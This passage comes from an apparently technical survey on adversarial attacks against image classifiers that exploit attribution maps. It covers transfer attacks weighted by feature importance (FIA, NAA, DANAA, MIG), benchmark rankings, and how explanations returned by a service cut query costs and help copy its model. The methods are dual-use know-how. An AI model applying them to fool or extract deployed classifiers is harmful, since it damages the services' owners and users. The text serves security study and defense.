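The success rate falls from left to right in every row, as expected, because under the same cap per pixel, any perturbation that fits inside the mask was also available to the full attack. In return, the attacker gets a perturbation that is smaller by other measures. Changing 40% of the pixels cuts the L0 size by 60%, and for the one-step attack it cuts the L2 size by about 37%. On CIFAR-10 with 60 steps of PGD, this lowers the success rate by just over one percentage point. But Hu and colleagues don't give the value of the cap, $\epsilon$, and if it was high, almost any large set of pixels might have been enough. Their mask raised the classifier's loss more than randomly chosen pixels did at every coverage, but they report no success rates for the random masks.

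The choice of integrated gradients is also questionable, because it measures how much each pixel contributes to the prediction, while sensitivity maps are better suited to small changes. The attacker has already computed the gradient and could rank pixels by its size, whereas integrated gradients requires computing many more gradients. Using it to build the mask therefore slows the attack on each image. Hu and colleagues report time savings of 80 to 97%, but these come from another part of the method, which skips images whose predicted class is unimportant or whose prediction is uncertain.

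### Saliency Attack and its separate object model

An attacker with only query access cannot compute the gradients behind these maps. In *Saliency Attack*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) still wanted to confine the perturbation to an important region, so that people would be less likely to notice it. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using only the scores it returned, and changed no pixel value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

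The attack gets its region from Pyramid Feature Attention, a separate network that detects the most noticeable objects in a picture. This network takes only the picture as input, so the region does not come from an explanation of the classifier, despite the attack's name. The region consists of the pixels that the network scores at least 0.1, roughly a third of the image on average. Dai and colleagues justify using this network instead of an explanation by observing that the bright parts of a gradient map tend to lie on the main object.

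The object network would mark the same region for every classifier. It would mark the boat even if a classifier recognised boats mainly by the water around them. This helps the attacker, who needs no gradients, surrogate model or queries to find the region. But the experiment can only show the benefit of knowing where the object is, not the benefit of knowing what the victim classifier relies on.

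The search divides the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps only the parts inside the region. It brightens or darkens one block at a time, queries the classifier, and ranks the blocks by how much each change reduces the correct class's lead. It then splits the best block into smaller ones, tries reversing the change in each, and keeps the reversals that help. It repeats this until the blocks are single pixels or nothing improves, then moves to the next-best block.

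With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 92.4% of images and changed 3.4% of the pixels on average. Square Attack, a strong query attack that perturbs the whole image, succeeded on 99.6% but changed 99% of the pixels. Dai and colleagues also used a distortion measure designed to match human judgement, with a cut-off below which people can barely see the change. Their attack succeeded and stayed below this cut-off on 85.8% of images, compared with 2.4% for Square Attack. Confining Square Attack to the same region raised its figure to only 22.8%.

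Most of the improvement therefore comes from the search and not from the region, and a further test on 1,000 images supports this.

| Where the search could look | Average queries | Success | Successful and nearly invisible | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% |
| Outside the region | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% |

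Limiting the search to the region reduced the number of queries by about a quarter and made the changes somewhat harder to see, but lowered the success rate by two percentage points. Searching outside the region still fooled the classifier on 78.2% of images, so the classifier was sensitive to much more than the main object.

The search is closer to an explanation of the victim model than the region is, because its block-by-block test is in effect an occlusion map that uses a faint perturbation instead of a grey patch. An attacker could also query the victim to build a complete explanation before starting the attack, for example by finding the set of pixels that is enough to cause an object detector's output.

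## Why do attacks on a classifier's important features carry over to other classifiers?

Transfer attacks are usually thought to work because classifiers trained for the same task rely partly on the same features of an object, such as the shape of a dog's ear, so damaging those features misleads all of them. From 2020, several groups used attribution methods to find such features inside a surrogate classifier and suppress them. Their attacks transferred much better than the ones they were compared with, but methods that don't use explanations have since outperformed them.

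### Overfitting to the surrogate

An iterated gradient attack follows the gradient of the surrogate's loss, even in directions that matter only to the surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The one-step sign attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 54.6%. An attack with ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The ten-step attack had overfitted ResNet-50, much as a model can overfit its training data, and it did worse than the one-step attack on all twelve of the other models and defences in the test.

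A common remedy is momentum. The attacker keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x^t, y) \rVert_1}$$

Here $\mu$ sets how much of the past gradients to keep, and the division stops a large gradient from dominating the sum. Directions that recur build up, while those that don't recur tend to cancel out. Momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. Most of the attacks below use momentum for their steps and differ in what they minimise or maximise.

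*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) offers an account of the directions specific to the surrogate. A classifier learns any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns that a person would take for noise. Different networks learn different patterns, while features of the object itself should matter to all of them. Earlier attacks on a network's internal features pushed them as far as possible from their clean values, so they used part of the allowed perturbation on patterns that only the surrogate used.

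### The Feature Importance-aware Attack

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) gives each internal feature a weight before attacking it. Let $h(x)$ be the list of feature values at a middle layer of the surrogate and $S_y$ the score of the true class. On a single image the gradient $\partial S_y / \partial h_j$ is noisy, so FIA averages it over $N$ copies of the image, each with a random selection of pixels blacked out:

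$$w = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial h}$$

Each mask $M_n$ is a grid of ones and zeros, and $C$ rescales the result to length one. The idea is that blacking out scattered pixels leaves the object recognisable but disturbs fine detail, so the gradients of object features stay steady from copy to copy while the others fluctuate and cancel. FIA computes the weights once, from the clean image, and then looks for the altered image $x'$ that minimises

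$$\sum_j w_j \, h_j(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

Minimising this sum lowers the features that support the true class and raises those that count against it.

Suppose the image is a dog behind a fence, and the middle layer has one feature for ears, one for fences, and one for a speckle pattern that only the surrogate has learned. Rescaling by $C$ would change all the weights by the same factor, so we can leave it out. The gradients of the "dog" score might be as follows.

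| Feature | Clean image | Masked copy 1 | Masked copy 2 | Masked copy 3 | Average of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fence | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Speckle | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose the pixel budget permits one of three changes. Change A lowers the speckle feature by 1. Change B lowers the ear feature by 0.8 and raises the fence feature by 0.6. Change C does the opposite of B.

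| Change | Total distortion | Weighted sum, clean gradient | Weighted sum, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| B | 1.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| C | 1.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

An attacker who maximises distortion can't tell B from C, although C makes the image more dog-like. With the clean gradient as weights, the attacker picks A, which does the most harm to the surrogate but none to a model without the speckle feature. With the averaged gradient, the attacker picks B, which also works on any other model that uses ears and fences in the same way. The example assumes, as FIA must, that the features whose gradients survive masking are the ones other models share.

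Wang, Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with the same cap of 16 on the change to each pixel value, ten steps and 30 masked copies. The table gives success rates for perturbations built on Inception-v3. The input-transformation attack is the strongest of that type they compared against Inception-v4. It randomly resizes and pads the image at each step and spreads the perturbation over patches.

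| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 100.0% | 41.6% | 29.7% | 38.6% |
| Unweighted feature distortion | 90.2% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| Input transformations | 98.1% | 70.5% | 56.3% | 57.7% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 83.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| FIA with input transformations | 98.8% | 87.8% | 74.4% | 82.4% |

They report average gains over earlier attacks of 9.5 percentage points on normally trained models and 12.8 on defended ones, which were trained on adversarial images. The 12.8 figure uses the better result for each pair of models from either FIA alone or FIA combined with input transformations. FIA alone beats the best earlier attack by an average of about 6 points on normal models and about 5 on defended ones, though it does worse than the best earlier attack on some defended models. The choice of surrogate also mattered.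 Momentum alone, built on VGG-16, fooled Inception-v4 on 81.1% of images, almost as many as FIA built on Inception-v3.

When Wang, Guo and colleagues replaced the averaged gradient with the clean one, transfer fell sharply on every model they tried, so the averaging matters as well as the use of a gradient. They also found that attacking middle layers worked best. This fits the hypothesis if early layers respond to edges and textures that say little about the class, and late layers are specialised to one network. However, they chose the layer, the number of copies and the share of blacked-out pixels based on success rates, partly on the same models for which they later reported results. They blacked out 30% of the pixels for normal targets and 10% for defended ones, but an attacker may not know which kind the target is.

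### Neuron attribution and DANAA

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, objected that FIA's gradients are unreliable for saturated features, and replaced the averaged gradient with a version of integrated gradients for internal features. Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) follows the straight line from a black image $\bar{x}$ to the actual image and gives feature $j$ the attribution

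$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial h_j} \, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})$. One derivative measures how the score responds to the feature and the other how the feature responds to the pixels. As with integrated gradients, the attributions satisfy completeness.

The exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every feature, nearly a million at each point on the line. Zhang, Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two derivatives vary independently along the line. The average of the product then becomes a product of averages:

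$$A_j \approx \big(h_j(x) - h_j(\bar{x})\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_y}{\partial h_j}\Big(\bar{x} + \tfrac{m}{n}(x - \bar{x})\Big)$$

The assumption can fail. Suppose a line has two steps, and the score's slope with respect to a feature is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. If the feature doesn't change in the first step and rises by 3 in the second, its true attribution is $2 \times 0 + 0 \times 3 = 0$. The shortcut multiplies the average slope, 1, by the total rise, 3, and gives 3.

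The attack then puts the altered image $x'$ in place of $x$ in the first factor and minimises the sum over all features. The baseline values $h_j(\bar{x})$ are constants, so they don't affect where the minimum lies. This leaves FIA's weighted sum with different weights. FIA averages the gradient over 30 masked copies of the image, while NAA uses 30 copies dimmed to different degrees. NAA uses dimmed copies because of the path integral, but little else of the integral remains in the attack after the shortcut.

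Dimming worked better in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' tests. When attacks built on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, NAA succeeded on 85.0% of images and FIA on 83.2%. NAA's advantage was about 3 points across all pairs of different normal models and more than 10 on adversarially trained models. Zhang, Wu and colleagues credit more accurate attributions, but they also suggest that the independence assumption helps because it ignores links between early and late layers that are peculiar to the surrogate. If so, a less exact explanation of the surrogate would make a better attack. They measured only success rates, which can't separate the two reasons.

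DANAA, short for Double Adversarial Neuron Attribution Attack, keeps the scheme and changes the path. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, start at the image and let an attack trace a crooked path, collecting the middle-layer gradients along the way:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left\{ x^t + r \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial S(x^t)}{\partial x^t}\right) + \text{Gaussian noise} \right\}$$

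The step size $r$ is 0.0025 and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.25, a hundred times as large. The path as written is therefore mostly random, and the weights are close to an average over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad. When attacks were built on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4, DANAA succeeded 86.8% of the time and NAA 83.0%. Jin and colleagues report an average gain over NAA of 7.1 points on adversarially trained models, but their individual results average closer to 6.

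In the same comparison, FIA scored 79.1% on Inception-v4, down from 83.2% a year earlier and 83.5% in its own paper. Each new attack beat a somewhat weaker version of the previous one. This is a reason to treat the results from 2021 to 2023 as a historical record and to look for tests by people who rerun every method themselves.

### Momentum integrated gradients

Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) works on pixels instead of internal features. At each step, it computes the integrated gradients of the current image and adds these, rather than the ordinary gradient, to the running sum. *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks* (2025) describes MIG as transferring better across architectures than existing methods, and the original work's full title presents it as an attack on both vision transformers and convolutional networks. A vision transformer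 cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first.

MIG improves on plain momentum. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) includes a rerun with ResNet-34 as the surrogate. In that rerun, MIG raised success from 36.8% to 52.2% on Inception-v3 and from 17.4% to 21.8% on a small vision transformer. But variance tuning, a 2021 method that averages gradients from random points near the image, beat MIG on six of the seven unseen models, including all four with transformer components.

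Attribution is probably not what makes MIG work. With a black baseline, the integrated gradient of a pixel is its brightness multiplied by its average gradient over dimmed copies of the image. Brightness is never negative, so multiplying by it can't reverse the gradient's sign, and the attack changes each pixel according to sign. MIG should therefore behave almost like SIM (Scale Invariant Method), a 2019 attack that averages the gradient over dimmed copies and isn't presented as an explanation method. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, both attacks use the same momentum, and their success rates differ by at most 1.2 points on all 13 models and defences.

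*Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (2024) introduces MuMoDIG, a successor to MIG that integrates from several baselines and makes each path monotone. Its attacks transfer much better than MIG's.

### Attack on Attention

FIA and related attacks use attribution to weight features, but an attacker can also suppress the attribution map itself. To cause wrong predictions, Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a loss on the surrogate's attention map, which marks the regions behind its prediction. They argued that classifiers attend to similar regions even when their weights differ, so a perturbation that draws attention away from the object should transfer. Later attacks apply the same idea to object detectors.

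Chen and colleagues altered 50,000 ImageNet images in this way and released them as the DAmageNet dataset. All 13 networks they tested got more than 85% of the images wrong, and most still got more than 70% wrong with defences or adversarial training. Because the attack changes only the loss, an attacker can combine it with other ways of improving transfer.

Suppressing the map does not seem to be enough by itself. A similar attack from the same period adds a term to the loss for the change in the Grad-CAM map. When Wang, Ge and colleagues reran it with ResNet-50 as the source model, it fooled VGG-16 on about 35% of images and a standard vision transformer, ViT, on fewer than 8%, which is no better than the plain iterated attack.

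### Where these attacks rank now

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks with the same images and the same pixel cap. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate for all the untargeted attacks in the next table. The table gives success rates for the attacks discussed so far, two newer attacks based on FIA, and two leading methods that use no attribution.

| Attack | Uses attribution | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
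|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | No | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| FIA | Yes | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| NAA | Yes | 61.6% | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| DANAA | Yes | 86.3% | 69.9% | 23.4% |
| SIM | No | 70.2% | 52.1% | 24.5% |
| MIG | Yes | 69.0% | 52.1% | 24.8% |
| MuMoDIG | Yes | 87.4% | 79.9% | 45.4% |
| P2FA | Yes | 97.9% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| BFA | Yes | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% |
| MEF | No | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
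| OPS | No | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

BFA and P2FA are the best of the attacks that change the loss function, and both use feature weights like FIA's. BFA computes its weights from intermediate images of an attack instead of from the clean image. P2FA perturbs the important features directly, several times, and then searches for pixels that produce the perturbed features. Older attacks now rank much lower. NAA, which beat FIA on every unseen model in 2022, now trails it on both convolutional networks in the table. NAA also fooled its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images, well below the roughly 98% that Zhang, Wu and colleagues usually obtained, so the rerun may not have used the best layer or settings.

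OPS leads by a wide margin without needing an explanation of the surrogate. It averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. MEF looks for perturbations in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the image or the model make little difference. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between families, because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. They also point out that many of the newer attacks succeed by computing many more gradients, and the benchmark does not hold the number of gradients equal.

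The results partly support the shared-features hypothesis. BFA and P2FA show that the internal features of one convolutional network are a good guide to attacking another. But an older attack called TAP, which distorts the features of all layers without importance weights and smooths the perturbation, fooled VGG-16 on over 93% of images and Inception-v3 on about 65%. FIA, which uses importance weights, fooled them on 71.2% and 40.2%. These attacks may well transfer because they disturb shared features, but an attacker apparently doesn't need an attribution map to find those features.

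Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, computed attribution maps along paths traced by transfer attacks, including MIG. On five networks, their maps scored 7.57% better on average than those of the method they extended, judged by how the class score changes as the top-ranked pixels are added or deleted. So a path that makes a good transfer attack can also make a good explanation. But each score concerns a single model, so these results don't establish that two models use the same features.

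### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Transfer from a convolutional network to a vision transformer is harder because the two process images so differently. In the benchmark, FIA scores 12.6% on ViT, slightly worse than momentum alone. The features it weights heavily in ResNet-50 seem to be of little importance to ViT.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that perturbations built on Inception-v3 fool a vision transformer far less often than perturbations built on the transformer fool Inception-v3. If transfer depended only on how many features two models share, it would be about equal in both directions. The difference may arise because the transformer relies mostly on features that Inception-v3 also uses, while Inception-v3 uses many more that the transformer does not, but the experiment did not test this.

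Still, *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that attacks transferred from transformers to convolutional networks, and took this as a sign that their feature extractors differ less than one might suspect. BFA's 52.7% on ViT is consistent with this. However, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings established on convolutional networks do not reliably hold on transformers. So an attacker whose surrogate is a transformer can't assume that the attribution map that worked best on ResNet will work best again.

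The benchmark has no comparable ranking for vision-language models, which take images and text together. Wang, Ge and colleagues only review the attacks on these models. They attribute transfer to the shared space in which the models represent pictures and words, and describe attacks that alter both at once. Whether feature weights like FIA's help attack these models remains an open question.

### Targeted transfer

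All the results above are for untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, the advantage of suppressing important features largely disappears. BFA, the best of FIA's descendants, produced the chosen class on 24.8% of images on ResNet-50 itself, 4.2% on VGG-16 and 1.0% on ViT. An attack designed for targeted transfer, which mixes the internal features of the altered image with those of other clean images, reached 54.2% on VGG-16 and 21.6% on ViT. Suppressing important features probably does worse because removing the evidence for "dog" makes another class score highest but doesn't determine which one.

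Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that targeted perturbations which transfer badly tend to concentrate their effect on a few features of the target class. In the last block of a small ResNet, the variance of the feature outputs was 54.5 for the least transferable of the attacks they plotted and 7.1 for the most transferable. Their attack therefore switches off the strongest features while building the perturbation, which forces the effect to spread to other features. It also uses Grad-CAM to find the salient region of the clean image, and trains the perturbation on random crops of that region as well as on the whole image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the usual cross-entropy loss, the attack raised the targeted success rate on DenseNet-121 from 33.5% to 81.5%, but on Inception-v3 only from 2.3% to 13.4%.

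## What does an attacker gain when a service returns explanations with its answers?

Unlike an attacker with white-box access, a query attacker can learn something new from an attribution map of the victim model. If a service hides its weights but returns a map of its own model with each answer, the attacker may learn from one request what would take thousands of requests to learn from scores and labels. Security researchers call such a map a side channel because it leaks information that the owner meant to keep hidden. Its usefulness to the attacker depends mainly on how closely it resembles the gradient.

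### Estimating a gradient from queries

A query attacker can measure a gradient by trial and error. They move the image slightly in a random direction $u_i$, record how the score $f$ changes, and repeat this for $q$ directions. The estimate is the average of the directions, each weighted by the change it caused:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x + \delta u_i) - f(x - \delta u_i)}{2\delta} \, u_i$$

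Directions that raise the score get positive weights and those that lower it get negative weights, so the average points roughly towards the true gradient $g$. The attacker then uses the estimate $\hat{g}$ in place of $g$ in an attack such as PGD.

With many pixel values, the lean is slight. The cosine of the angle between $\hat{g}$ and $g$ measures it, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. A theorem from Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, implies that for $n$ pixel values

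$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{q}{n + q - 1}$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, so a gradient estimate from 100 random directions has a squared cosine with the gradient of 0.00066, or a cosine of about 0.026. Suppose, for illustration, that the service returns an explanation whose cosine with the gradient is 0.3; the actual value varies with the map, the model and the image. To match a cosine of 0.3 with random directions, the attacker would need $0.09 \times 150{,}527 / 0.91$, or roughly 15,000 directions, at two queries each. A small step along the explanation changes the score almost 12 times as much as a step of the same L2 size along the estimate from 100 directions.

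Hard labels make the estimate only a little worse. The attacker takes random steps from the boundary between two classes and records which side each one lands on. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives an expected cosine for one such attack that comes to 0.021 for the same 100 directions.

### The explanation as a search direction

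Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, designed three attacks for different kinds of returned map. The first suits signed maps that resemble the gradient, such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. It mixes the explanation $e$, rescaled to length 1, into every random direction:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, u + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\, e$$

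Here $u$ is random noise. At $\lambda = 1$ the attacker ignores the explanation. At $\lambda = 0$ they search only along it, so the estimate is the explanation multiplied by how much the score changes along it.

The parameter $\lambda$ trades variance against bias. Variance is the scatter from using a limited number of random directions, and bias is the error that remains however many the attacker uses. If each entry of $u$ has variance 1, the squared bias is $(1-\lambda)^2 \lVert g \rVert^2 (1 - \cos^2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $e$ and $g$. Random directions alone give zero bias and a variance of $(n+1)\lVert g \rVert^2 / q$. The explanation alone gives zero variance and a squared bias of $\lVert g \rVert^2(1 - \cos^2\theta)$.

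Between these ends, the formula that Quan and colleagues give for the variance is wrong. Expanding the estimator directly gives

$$\frac{1}{q}\Big( \lambda^2 (n+1) \lVert g \rVert^2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)\big[(n+2)(g \cdot e)^2 + \lVert g \rVert^2\big] \Big)$$

Their formula has only $4(g \cdot e)^2$ in place of the square bracket. The missing part grows with $n$ because the score change along the explanation also multiplies the noise vector $u$, whose squared length is about $n$. The next table uses 100 directions and a cosine of 0.3 and gives all values as multiples of $\lVert g \rVert^2$.

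| $\lambda$ | Squared bias | Variance, published formula | Variance, direct expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,505 | 1,505 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 376 | 410 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 15.1 | 27.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

The error in the formula is largest where the attacker relies most on the explanation, but the paper's qualitative conclusion still holds. The derivative of the corrected variance with respect to $\lambda$ is positive at both ends of $\lambda$'s range and changes linearly between them, so the variance always falls as the explanation gets more weight.

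These raw totals overstate the advantage, because an attacker cares about the direction of an estimate and can rescale its length. With the best rescaling, the expected squared error is 99.93% of $\lVert g \rVert^2$ using random directions alone and 91% using the explanation alone. The explanation is therefore much closer to the gradient than random directions are, though still not close.

The scale of the noise matters too. With variance 1 per entry, the noise vector is about 388 long, while the explanation has length 1. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the value Quan and colleagues used in their experiments, the explanation would make almost no difference to the estimate. If the noise vector instead has a length of about 1, the same mix gives a cosine of about 0.29. The large savings they report suggest that their noise vector's length was much closer to 1 than to 388.

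A fixed $\lambda$ does not depend on how good the explanation is. Cheng and colleagues use a few queries to estimate the cosine and then calculate the best weight. Under their rule, an attacker whose prior direction has a cosine of 0.3 should use it alone unless each estimate can include more than about 7,400 random directions. Ma and colleagues show how much a poor choice of weight can reduce the cosine under hard labels. If the same prior is one of 100 equally weighted directions, the expected cosine is only about 0.05, while the best combination of those directions would reach 0.30. Both groups took their prior directions from surrogate models, but the same mathematics applies to a returned explanation.

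### Maps without signs and maps unlike the gradient

Many services and software libraries draw maps from absolute values because they look cleaner. Such a map lacks the signs that tell an attacker whether to brighten or darken each pixel. For this case, Quan and colleagues use the map to set the width of the random sampling:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, u + \sqrt{1 - \lambda}\, |e| \odot u$$

The noise is then larger at pixels that the map marks as important, and the attacker has to find the signs through queries. Suppose the gradient's values follow a bell curve and the map gives their exact sizes, so the attacker needs only the signs to know the full gradient. By a rough calculation from Cheng and colleagues' theorem, sampling 100 directions with noise widths set by these sizes gives a cosine of about 0.045 with the true gradient, as good as 300 ordinary directions.

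The third attack is for signed maps that differ too much from the gradient to serve as a direction. Examples are Grad-CAM's coarse regions and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that lets only positive signals flow back through the network. Quan and colleagues fine-tune a surrogate on the loss $L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{expln}}$. The first term is meant to penalise the surrogate when it ranks another class above the victim's answer. The second is the distance between the victim's map and the surrogate's, computed by the same method. The attacker then takes gradients from the surrogate, which only has to reproduce the victim's map, so the attack works even if that map is a poor direction. But the attacker has to know which explanation method the service uses and be able to differentiate through it. That rules out LIME, which explains an answer by fitting a simple model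 to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image.

### How many queries the explanations saved

Quan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. The soft-label attacks were untargeted with an L2 budget of 1.25, and the hard-label attacks were targeted with a budget of 12.5. The table gives success rates after 1,000 and 8,000 queries.

| Explanation | How the attacker used it | Soft label, 1,000 | Soft label, 8,000 | Hard label, 1,000 | Hard label, 8,000 |
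|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7% | 20% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Gradient | Search direction | 76.7% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 100% |
| Gradient | Sampling widths | 10.0% | 46.7% | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| Gradient | Surrogate training | 53.3% | 63.3% | 6.3% | 46.6% |
| SmoothGrad | Search direction | 26.7% | 26.7% | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| SmoothGrad | Sampling widths | 17.7% | 48.6% | 1.7% | 32.2% |
| SmoothGrad | Surrogate training | 60.0% | 66.7% | 5.1% | 54.2% |
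| Integrated gradients | Search direction | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 76.3% |
| Integrated gradients | Sampling widths | 6.7% | 33.3% | 1.7% | 32.2% |
| Integrated gradients | Surrogate training | 11.7% | 53.3% | 3.4% | 33.9% |

The paper's main result is a tenfold cut in queries for the same success rate when the attacker uses one of these three maps as a search direction. The table is consistent with this, since even integrated gradients did better after 1,000 queries than no explanation did after 8,000. Absolute-value versions of the maps cut queries by a factor of three to five with soft labels and about two with hard labels, close to the rough calculation above. Using Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation maps as a search direction was worse than having no map, but using them to train a surrogate cut soft-label queries by a factor of two to three. LIME maps helped little.

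Bias is clear in the soft-label results. With SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as search directions, the success rate did not rise between 1,000 and 8,000 queries. Cheng and colleagues' method started lower but reached 33.3% with either map, probably because it adjusts the weight to the map's quality. Surrogate training had more than twice SmoothGrad's success rate with soft labels, although Quan and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad as a search direction.

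The gradient rows are a special case because if the service returns the signed gradient of the predicted class's probability, the attacker has the direction of the cross-entropy gradient, up to a change of sign. An untargeted PGD attack needs white-box access only to get this direction, so the attacker can run one without knowing the weights.

Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the tenfold figure. First, the success rates appear to come from fewer than the 100 test images the paper mentions. Rates over 100 images would be whole percentages, but most of the soft-label rates match counts out of 30 and the hard-label ones match counts out of 59, so differences of ten points may be chance. Second, the attack without explanations was a basic one. QEBA, a stronger hard-label attack that uses gradients from five surrogate models, reached 39.0% after 8,000 queries, about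 twice the basic attack's rate but still far below the 98% or more achieved with gradient and SmoothGrad maps.

Query counts can also understate how much computation an attack requires. In *SoK*, a systematisation of 25 privacy attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out that one request for an explanation may make the server evaluate the model many times. If the service charges for these evaluations or limits them, a tenfold cut in requests may reduce the attacker's bill or quota use by much less than tenfold.

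### Copying the model in order to fool it

An attacker can also use explanations to copy the whole model and then attack the copy with white-box methods. Gradients are especially revealing because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one explanation reveals the whole model except for a constant. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of a convolutional network for MNIST reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. For larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold. A later attack copied a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million, though that is still a very large number.

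Explanations help an attacker copy some models more than others. Quan and colleagues trained copies to match both the victim's predictions and its explanation maps. On CIFAR-10, matching gradients cut the queries needed for a given accuracy by 84% from about 10,000, a saving they valued at $2,100 at 25 cents a query. On chest X-rays, most maps made little difference, and some made the copy worse. The X-ray model's gradients were very small, which Quan and colleagues attributed to overfitting, so its maps may have contained little information useful for training the copy.

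*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) describes an attacker who copies a cloud model, runs the fast gradient sign method on the copy and sends the results to the original. But a copy that gives the same answers isn't necessarily a good surrogate for an attack. *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports that perturbations from copied CIFAR-10 models transferred well when the copy had the same architecture as the victim, but poorly when the architectures differed, even though the two models usually agreed on ordinary images. Explanations might help, because matching the victim's maps forces the copy to have similar sensitivities as well as similar answers. The surrogate-training results above suggest this, but Quan and colleagues did not test whether their fully copied models produced better attacks.

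### Attacks that survive when a service stops explaining

Oksuz and colleagues list six roles that explanations play in attacks. An explanation can supply gradients, point to the decision boundary, guide the choice of queries, or serve as a training target for a surrogate model. It can also provide a statistic for membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, or a representation from which an attacker can reconstruct a private input. The gradient, query and surrogate roles correspond to Quan and colleagues' three attacks on predictions.

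They also separate what the attacker does with an explanation from how the attacker gets it. An attacker may request it from the service, derive it from predictions or a surrogate model, obtain a report made for another user, get it through privileged access to the model, or use a global explanation the owner has published. Turning off the explanation endpoint blocks only the first route. In one model-copying study they review, explanations the attacker derived still gave part of the advantage of returned ones.

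Attackers who target predictions can also produce their own explanation maps. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, compute a Grad-CAM map on a local surrogate and estimate the victim's gradient only inside the region the map highlights. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (2024) describes how to estimate a gradient map of the victim from queries alone and use it in transfer attacks, which raised success rates by 1.4% on average. An attacker can also build maps from the boxes that an object detector returns.

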